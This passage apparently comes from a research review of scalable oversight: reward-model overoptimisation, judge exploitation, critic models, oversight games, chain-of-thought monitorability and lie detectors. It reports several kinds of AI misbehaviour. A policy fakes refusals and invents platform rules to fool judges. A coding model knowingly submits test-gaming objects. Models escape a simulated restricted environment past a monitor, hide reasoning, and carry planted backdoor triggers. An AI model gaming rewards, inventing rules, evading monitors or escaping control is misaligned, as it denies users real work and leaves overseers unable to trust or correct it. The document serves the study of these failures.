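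The best-of-N peak comes from setting the slope of the curve to zero. Since R = αd − βd², the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β)

At twice that distance, d = α/β, the gold score is back at 0 and the policy is no better than when it started. The table shows what happens if a better reward model halves β and leaves α unchanged.

| Invented figures | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 | α = 0.6, β = 0.1 |
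|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | 1.5 | 3 |
| N at the peak | About 25 | About 22,000 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Gold score at d = 3 | 0 | 0.9 |

Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. A developer who sampled 22,000 answers would get the best possible result from the second reward model and no benefit from the first. With more samples than that, quality would fall under the second model too.

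For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd. Here α/β is in an exponent, so a modest reduction in β moves the peak a long way. The distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the outputs and to overoptimise them. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

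### What larger reward models and more data changed

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α was almost the same at every size, so a larger proxy helped mainly by delaying and softening the decline.

The two coefficients may correspond to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus random noise. Selecting for the score then selects partly for noise, and the share of any increase that is real is

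Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, true quality rises half as fast as the score. But with bell-shaped noise it never stops rising, so noise alone can't explain the peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of the answers it saw but isn't true of very long ones. On this account, larger reward models have a lower β because they stay accurate further from their training data.

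Training on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though the pattern was less regular than for size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, larger reward models generally improved faster with extra data. Showing the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

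Developers commonly limit how far the policy may move, usually with a penalty on KL divergence. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance. The formula suggests that collecting fresh comparisons during training would help more. If a developer retrained the reward model in k equal stages and the coefficients stayed the same, the final gold score would rise by βd log k. The gain would be largest for poor reward models, which have a high β. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it.

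### The gold model is also a model

The size trend is encouraging, but it describes how well small reward models imitate a larger one. The gold model and the proxies all had the same GPT-3 architecture, and the largest proxy was half the gold model's size. A proxy that resembles its gold model will tend to give similar scores, even where the gold model's scores are odd. Human raters might be harder to imitate, in which case β would fall more slowly as proxy size increases.

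The gold model's scores could be odd. With N = 30,000, the riddle answer that the proxy scored highest was a remark about potholes damaging vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, higher than its score for the sponge, so it counts as an improvement in this experiment. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the answers people choose and what they want, which would add further error in real training.

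Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the curves might not hold for policies that can.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so the policy's own probabilities act as an implicit reward. These methods may still be prone to overoptimisation, even though there is no separate score to exploit.

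Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three direct alignment methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven limits on how far the policy could move from its starting point. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the dataset. As the limit loosened, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With the loosest limits, the policy was usually at its best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

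Size helped here too. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest from its starting point, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or no sign of it with IPO. This may be partly because smaller models relied more on simple features. The smallest model's implicit reward depended much more on the length of a summary than the larger models' rewards did. But the decline persisted when the researchers corrected for length, so length was not the only cause.

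In these methods the policy and the reward are the same network, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a larger reward model from that of a larger policy. The experiment also doesn't settle the shape of the curve. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the form of their best-of-N formula.

### How much more preference data can buy

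Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed one and tested it with newer models. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. This is a better stand-in for real oversight because the gold model was far larger than the proxies and came from a different family.

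Their theory treats optimisation as picking a good answer from a large pool, using comparisons between some of its members. If gold scores in the pool follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of the pool relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

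The first limit grows with the square root of K, which matches the straight initial rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The comparisons provide no useful information about other answers, so a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of m random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as m grows, roughly as √(2 log m). Once the second limit applies, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to increase the allowed divergence only in proportion to log(pM).

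To test the prediction, the researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding new requests as they went. They then used each proxy to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 other requests, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy model, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. The pattern held when they added noise to the preferences, which changed about a third of the labels.

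A formula based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the smallest model's results didn't show which formula was better. Under either formula, adding data soon helps very little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. A second increase of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total, or 150 million under the log M formula.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that overoptimisation under best-of-N was worse when proxies were trained on less data or noisier labels, and that in some cases true quality fell from the start, without any initial improvement.

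Aouad and colleagues varied the size of the proxy to check that the same formula fitted at every size. The formula has no term for size, so it doesn't show how much a larger reward model would help. They also used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer couldn't do. They selected among existing answers instead of training a policy, which puts less pressure on the proxy than reinforcement learning would.

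### Larger reward models that are easier to fool

Comparisons within one controlled series of models favour larger ones, but comparisons across the reward models that developers can download give less consistent results. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one designed to appeal to a reward model. The flaws include invented authority, missing steps in an argument and the removal of necessary caveats. Most of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance, and in those the flawed answer has about the same length and structure as the sound one. The researchers tested eight reward models on 967 of the pairs.

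| Reward model | Parameters | Preferred the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 74.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% |

The largest model did worse than one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Within the InternLM2 family, the larger model did 10 points better, which agrees with the controlled experiments. But the two 8-billion-parameter models differed by 12 points, so how a reward model is built can matter as much as a tenfold difference in size.

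Every model also had weaknesses that don't show in its average score. When the flawed answer in a pair had its caveats removed, GRM chose the sound answer only 21% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A policy trained against GRM could exploit that weakness no matter how well GRM did elsewhere.

Some of these weaknesses can be repaired without retraining the reward model. The researchers looked for directions in the model's internal activity that distinguished the flawed answers it had wrongly preferred, then removed the influence of those directions on its score. This raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by an average of 21.1 points.

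Testing a reward model on fixed preference pairs involves no optimisation against it, so the test can't show how long the model would stay reliable in training. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no visible relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs and the quality of the policy.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Having a reward model reason in writing before it gives a score can also strengthen it, using more computation but no extra parameters. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason this way with judges that give a score immediately.

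The researchers followed Gao and colleagues' design, with the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models to predict those scores. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these Qwen3 judges for up to 1,200 steps.

The plain judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the gold score generally peaked higher and started to fall later, as in 2022. But by the end of training, policies had badly exploited judges of every size. Most policies were getting the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores had fallen.

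With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score, the usual measure of success, kept rising. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had stopped answering requests. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a fake marker for the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned what the user had asked for. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, and continued to do so even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the trick.

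The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o3 (92.4%).

This result undermines the gold-model method as well as the judges. An experiment with a gold model can detect exploitation of the proxy only if the same exploit doesn't also raise the gold model's score. Overoptimisation didn't show in the curve for the reasoning judges and became clear only from reading the outputs.

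The reasoning judges learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning, which may be why they shared its blind spot. Reasoning judges trained without those examples led to the usual pattern of a rising training score and a low gold score, as did a plain 14-billion-parameter judge given a list of marking criteria from the gold judge. On fixed answers, that plain judge agreed with the gold judge slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Judges that perform about equally well on fixed answers can therefore lead to very different policies.

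### Stronger judges with a checklist

Marking criteria can make a judge's task easier by letting it check an answer against each item on a list written for that request, instead of rating the answer as a whole. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such lists to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

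At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly accepted as met but all three panel members rejected.

| Newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, from start to end of training | 39% to 65% | 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, range during training | 15% to 21% | 19% to 28% |

With the strong judge, the rate was lower and did not grow. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. An 8-billion-parameter policy thoroughly fooled this same strong judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the judge may have been harder to fool here partly because it had to answer narrower questions.

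Even the strong judge could check answers only against the listed criteria. Panel models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model when they used the criteria, but preferred the original when they judged the answers as a whole. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A better judge can't correct for this, because most of the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so adding material raised the score and adding errors lowered it only a little.

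Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to tell when to stop training, which none of the gold-model experiments provide. They had the policy write answers while it could see the criteria, then measured how much less likely the same answers were when it couldn't. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what the criteria ask for. It tracked the panel's score in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of the panel score's peak. The weak judge's score kept rising until about the end of training.

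### Judges with no answer to compare

In Zhou's school mathematics experiment, larger judges were harder to fool but still accepted most wrong answers. A similar experiment in programming involved no training. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them without running them. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on hidden tests. When the judge picked the program it rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

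When an 8-billion-parameter judge chose from the same programs, the difference was 38 points. Requiring that judge to write its own solution first reduced the difference to 23 points. The same requirement made the small judge worse, raising its difference from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Adding more judges to the reward was counterproductive. When Zhou trained the mathematics policy to satisfy three judges from different families at once, the share of wrong answers that a separate 14-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 56% to 85%, while the policy's accuracy didn't change. Wrong answers that pass three different judges are apparently likely to pass a fourth.

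### Do more capable policies exploit a flawed reward more?

The comparisons so far have varied the judge or reward model. In practice the policy improves too, which could increase or reduce the damage from overoptimisation. A more capable policy may be better at finding the reward's errors, but it is also better at earning the reward by doing the task as intended.

Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation. They had expected it to overoptimise faster, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same difference between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, as they acknowledge, but Mahmoud and colleagues' results agree. They tested policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and for each, the share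 of wrongly accepted medical criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

In other experiments, larger policies exploited the reward less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger Qwen model judged which outputs had exploited the reward.

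| Outputs that exploited the reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Form and keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |

Larger policies exploited both rewards less, and replacing the worse reward with the better one helped at every size. But exploitation under the worse reward hardly fell between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Even the largest policy gave worse answers than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

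The trend also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, the reward was 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and minus 1 for anything else. As the policy grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, exploitation fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with the DAPO algorithm but stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO. The effect of policy size under one algorithm may therefore not hold for others.

Some evidence suggests that larger policies may be better at finding exploits in programming tasks. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, rewarded Qwen coding models for passing tests with three loopholes. For instance, a program could return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but almost none of the complete ones. They observed that larger models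 began to reason explicitly about how to satisfy the tests. In their main experiment, which used a 14-billion-parameter model, hacks rose to about 65% of solutions.

This model first got better at programming. The share of complete tests it passed peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12% as hacking became dominant. Early on, the model's written reasoning described the fake object as a legitimate solution. By step 140, the model acknowledged that the object didn't solve the problem and submitted it anyway because the tests would accept it.

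Removing the flawed reward suppressed this behaviour without erasing it. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%. After 80 steps they switched back, and hacking returned to 25% of solutions in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as a general rule that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Its hypothesis is that a reward reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can earn the same score, and optimisation pushes models towards whichever is easier to produce. The experiments with larger policies don't support the general rule.

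The results could differ because some exploits are harder to learn than others. Any model can learn to refuse, so a small policy finds that shortcut as easily as a large one, which needs it less. But a small policy may not know enough about how tests work to replace a program's output with an object that equals everything. If so, larger policies would abandon crude exploits and adopt sophisticated ones, and the trend seen in an experiment would depend on which kind was available.

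The damage also depends on how many problems the policy gets wrong, because those are the answers a judge can overrate. Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with policies of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that could not reason in writing and solved only 18% to 42% of the problems before training. After training, the judge overstated their accuracy by 53 to 64 percentage points, compared with 9 to 13 points for policies that could reason in writing. On this account, a more capable policy is safer only while its tasks stay the same, because it would get as many problems wrong as before if the tasks became harder.

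A small policy model can also find an elaborate exploit. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, after about a thousand steps of training, an 8-billion-parameter model invented platform policies that fooled a judge fifteen times its size.

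## Whether overseers gain faster than the models they oversee

Most experiments so far upgraded one model, such as a debater, an explainer or a reward model, and measured the effect on accuracy. In practice the overseer and the model it oversees improve together, so an overseer can get better and still fall behind.

An overseer can improve and still win less often, because under Elo ratings the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Suppose every 100 points of general ability add 60 points to a model's rating as an overseer and 100 points to its rating as an opponent trying to get something past an overseer. An overseer that starts level with its opponent wins half the time. After both gain 200 points of general ability, the overseer's rating has risen by 120 and its opponent's by 200, so the overseer is 80 points behind and wins only 39% of the time.

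### Critics and the answers they criticise

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of this kind at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained each model both to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries. Because the model learned the two tasks together, it could draw on the same knowledge for both.

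When readers saw eight criticisms from the best model, they found about 50% more flaws in the summaries. They found flaws that the writers had deliberately made hard to spot 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers accepted about the same share of the readers' criticisms as valid in both conditions (71% and 73%), so the help didn't just make readers pickier.

The researchers used five models to see how this changed with model strength. Because the models had different pretraining data, the researchers ranked them by how well they had learned the training tasks instead of by parameter count. Each model then criticised its own summaries and those written by each of the others.

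Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which people found nothing wrong rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. Even when people had noticed a flaw in a summary, critics were less likely to make a helpful criticism of it if a stronger model had written it. But stronger models were also better critics, and in this experiment their criticism improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise. As a result, stronger models made helpful criticisms of their own summaries more often than weaker models did of theirs.

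The main weakness of this result is that people's judgements served as the ground truth. Readers without help found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries, and readers with help in 78%, so people working alone evidently miss a lot. If they miss more in the work of stronger models, the measured trend could be too favourable. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks with exact answers, such as adding six-digit numbers. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was a general law, and didn't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

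### What a model can detect and what it can explain

A critic is most useful if it can explain to a person every flaw that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing three abilities on a single scale, the quality of the answer that each one produces:

- **Generating:** take one answer from the model.
- **Discriminating:** take two answers and keep the one that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
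- **Critiquing:** take two answers, have the model criticise both, and keep the one whose criticism people judge to be less serious.

One way to score a selector is to compare the answer it keeps with one picked at random from the same two answers. A perfect selector would score 75%, because half the time the random pick would be the answer it kept, which counts as half a win, and the rest of the time the selector's answer would be better. A selector that chose at random would score 50%.

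Models were better at discriminating and critiquing than at generating, except where they couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, they were also better at discriminating than at critiquing, by about the same margin at every level of model strength. Stronger models wrote better critiques but came no closer to explaining every flaw they could detect. Results on the artificial tasks varied, and on addition models were better at critiquing than at discriminating.

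Part of the margin on summaries may come from cues other than flaws that a model could have explained. For example, a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor and mark a summary down without finding anything wrong with it.

Later experiments with critic models had mixed results. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, judges scored almost as well as the critic they read, so little accuracy was lost in the explanation, although the judges may simply have deferred to the critic. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions better than it learned to lead a judge to the right verdict. Neither experiment paired critics of several sizes with answers from models of several sizes, as the 2022 study did, so that study's finding that critics gain faster still lacks a modern test.

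### Separate ratings for overseers and opponents

Engels and colleagues measured both sides more systematically by having 14 models play oversight games against each other, with each model playing both overseer and opponent. The models' general ratings, from the chat leaderboard, ranged from 1103 to 1377.

The researchers then related a model's rating in each role, E, to its general rating, g. With the flat stretches they expected at both ends, the relationship has three parts:

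- E = E₁ if g is below g₁
- E = E₁ + m(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ if g is above g₂

The slope m is the number of game points that a model gains for each point of general ability.

The first test used a simple counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win from there, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can then add enough to make the two moves sum to five. Models wrote programs to play the game. The models' ratings were flat at the low end, rose in the middle and were flat again once models had found the winning strategy, though some of the weaker models didn't fit the pattern well.

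In the oversight games, the team used a straight line unless the data justified adding a flat stretch.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises |
| Simulated escape from a company | Rises | Mostly flat |

A fourth game, based on inspecting code, went the other way, with the opponent's rating rising faster than the overseer's.

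In debate, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were the opponent. The main results used TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. The pattern was similar for QuALITY stories and logic puzzles, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ratings barely changed for either role. Each set had only 20 questions.

The debaters' flat rating is what we would expect if greater skill helped the true and false sides equally. This is less encouraging than the result from Khan and colleagues, whose judges became more accurate as debaters improved. The same effect here would have lowered the debaters' rating. In these games, more capable judges did better, but judges did not clearly benefit from better debaters.

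In the party game Mafia, one player is secretly the Mafia and removes a villager each night. During the day, everyone discusses who the Mafia might be and votes to remove a suspect. The villagers are the overseers, and their rating rose faster with general ability than the Mafia's did. However, there were five villagers, and upgrading the overseer meant upgrading all of them. These rates of improvement might change with a different number of players or with villagers of mixed ability.

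These slopes apply when the overseer is a model that improves along with its opponent. If the overseer is a person, only the opponent's slope matters. On these results, a human judge's performance would hold steady as debaters improved, but a human villager would lose more often as liars improved, even though model villagers improved faster than the liars.

### Chains of overseers

If an overseer can't reliably supervise a much stronger model, it might supervise a slightly stronger one, which could then supervise the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of each step's chance of success.

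Adding steps makes each one easier but gives the chain more chances to fail. The trade-off is simplest to work out when both slopes are 1. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and n the number of equal steps. Let A be the overseer's advantage, meaning how many game points it would lead by against an opponent of the same general ability. Each step then covers a gap of G/n, and

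chance of success = [1/(1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]^n

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | No advantage: each step | No advantage: whole chain | 400-point advantage: each step | 400-point advantage: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 32% | 3% | 82% | 56% |

If the overseer has no advantage, chaining makes oversight less likely to succeed. The overseer loses even a tiny step about half the time, so each added step is another chance to lose. With a 400-point advantage, two steps work better than one because each is much easier. Adding a third makes each step only slightly easier, which doesn't make up for having to succeed again. An overseer with this advantage would win each step at most 91% of the time, however small the steps.

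Chaining therefore can't compensate for a game that favours the opponent. It can help when the overseer already has an advantage, but in this example it raises the chance of success only from 50% to 58%.

The team then used the measured slopes and starting points to estimate the chance of success in each game, choosing the best number of steps for each. At a gap of 400 points, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia and about 10% for the other two games. The estimates fell further as the gap widened.

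Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks an answer at random is right half the time. The other games' figures are much lower, but a random player almost never wins those games. In Mafia, detection improved faster than deception, but an overseer 400 points weaker than its opponent still usually lost, so comparing the slopes isn't enough to tell whether oversight works.

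A developer would also have to repeat the chain for each new generation of models. If each repetition had a 90% chance of success, the chance of seven generations without a failure would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

### How far the games can be trusted

The 400-point estimates go beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. They assume that the fitted lines continue without flattening out. The real chances would be lower if overseers stopped improving before their opponents did, and higher if opponents stopped first.

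The leaderboard is also an imperfect measure of general ability, since it rewards pleasing users. The researchers suspect that this explains some of the scatter among weaker models in the counting game. The slopes are in game points per leaderboard point, so they could change if the leaderboard rewarded something else. This would matter less for comparing which role gains faster, since each model has the same general rating in both roles.

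The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers instructed the models to act as opponents but didn't train them for the role. In the simulated escape, models of different ability tended to use similar strategies, which may be why stronger ones didn't escape more often. Models trained over a long period to defeat an overseer could have a much steeper slope.

The most doubtful assumption in the calculation for chains is that the steps are independent. If models increasingly make the same mistakes, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest, a flaw that one overseer misses is more likely to get past the next one too. The calculation also assumes that winning a game is enough to make the next model a trustworthy overseer. But a model that had fooled its overseer once would then oversee the next step.

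### The effort of correcting larger models

Once an overseer has found a failure, developers have to correct it, and the effort this takes may also change with size. Canale modelled the effort for each kind of failure as

effort = a × N^α

where N is the number of parameters. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model. With α = 0.6, for example, a model ten times larger takes about four times as much effort to correct. If α is above 1, correction takes a growing share of a budget that rises in proportion to size.

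Canale estimated α in two studies. One reanalysed public data on Pythia text classifiers, which other researchers had trained to resist inputs designed to fool them. It measured effort as the computation needed to cut the attackers' success rate to 10%. In the other, Canale trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models until each kind of failure fell below a set rate.

| Failure to correct | Model sizes | α (95% interval) |
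|---|---|---|
| Being fooled by adversarial inputs | 8 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) |
| False answers to misleading questions | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) |
| Risky answers about power, survival and wealth | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) |
| Agreeing with whatever the user believes | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) |

The effort needed to correct the first three failures grew more slowly than model size. The result for agreeing with users was too uncertain to classify. Before any correction, that failure rose with model size from 61% of answers to 96%, but the number of training examples needed to correct it did not clearly rise.

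The result for false answers is weaker than it looks because the largest model had far less to correct. It started with a 12% error rate, compared with 53% for the smallest, and the target was 10%. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's starting error rate, α rose to 0.57 and its interval reached 1.

Effort also seemed to grow faster among the larger models. For both false and risky answers, the local value of α at 72 billion parameters was close to 1, though with wide uncertainty. One would expect this if a failure has several causes and the effort needed to correct them grows at different rates. Suppose one cause takes 10 × N^0.5 units of effort and another takes 0.1 × N^1.5. At N = 1, the first makes up 99% of the total, and α appears to be about 0.5. By N = 100 they are equal, and by N = 10,000 the second takes a hundred times as much effort as the first.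 A researcher who tested only small models would badly underestimate the effort needed to correct large ones.

In a further test, removing a hidden behaviour depended heavily on the overseer knowing what to look for. Canale planted the behaviour in five models, making them give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When the training left out the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The estimates of α from the Qwen2.5 models leave out the effort of finding failures, which oversight has to provide.

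### Monitoring what models write and do

Developers increasingly use AI models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own while another model monitors them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A monitor may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

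Written reasoning is good evidence only if the model relies on it. Xin (2026) tested this in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* with a puzzle in which the model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the wrong arrangement, the model was relying on the written reasoning.

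Answers followed the altered step 16% to 18% of the time in Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters and 97% to 100% of the time in those with 14 billion. The gap was partly because small models couldn't follow altered steps at all. But larger models still relied more on the steps when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct before the change.

This is good news for monitoring, but it applies to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. When models had to answer immediately, none did better than guessing on puzzles with four or more swaps. On puzzles with two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. As models improve, they can do more without writing out steps, and a monitor that reads their reasoning may see less of it. Xin also cites earlier work in which larger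 models relied less on their written reasoning on many ordinary tasks.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarised a report by the UK institute, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

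AISI's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

In one of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected version, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. A newer model, which the institute didn't identify, had a success rate of 32%, so the rate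 did not rise with every new model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

These figures show that overseen models have recently been improving quickly on tests much closer to real use than Mafia or a debate about trivia. The figures compare these models with each other, so they don't measure how much a better monitor would recover.

### Lie detectors and model size

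A monitor that reads a model's internal activity doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. It may also improve automatically as the overseen model grows, if larger models represent the difference between truth and lies more clearly. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested whether this helps in training, using Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They extended a method from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025):

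1. The researchers train a simple classifier to tell honest answers from deceptive ones by the model's internal activity.
2. The classifier checks pairs of answers, one honest and one deceptive, and flags those that look deceptive.
3. A reliable but expensive judge scores the flagged answers, and a cheap judge who is easily fooled scores the rest. Both judges are simulated.
4. The scores determine which answer in each pair counts as preferred. A reward model learns these preferences, and the researchers train the original model against it.

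The simulated preferences favour a lie over the truth 73% of the time if the detector misses it, and 12% of the time if the detector flags it. With a detector that catches 80% of lies, a typical lie would win about 24% of comparisons (0.2 × 73% + 0.8 × 12%). But if the reward model can learn which lies the detector misses, it will still score those above the truth, and training will push the model towards them.

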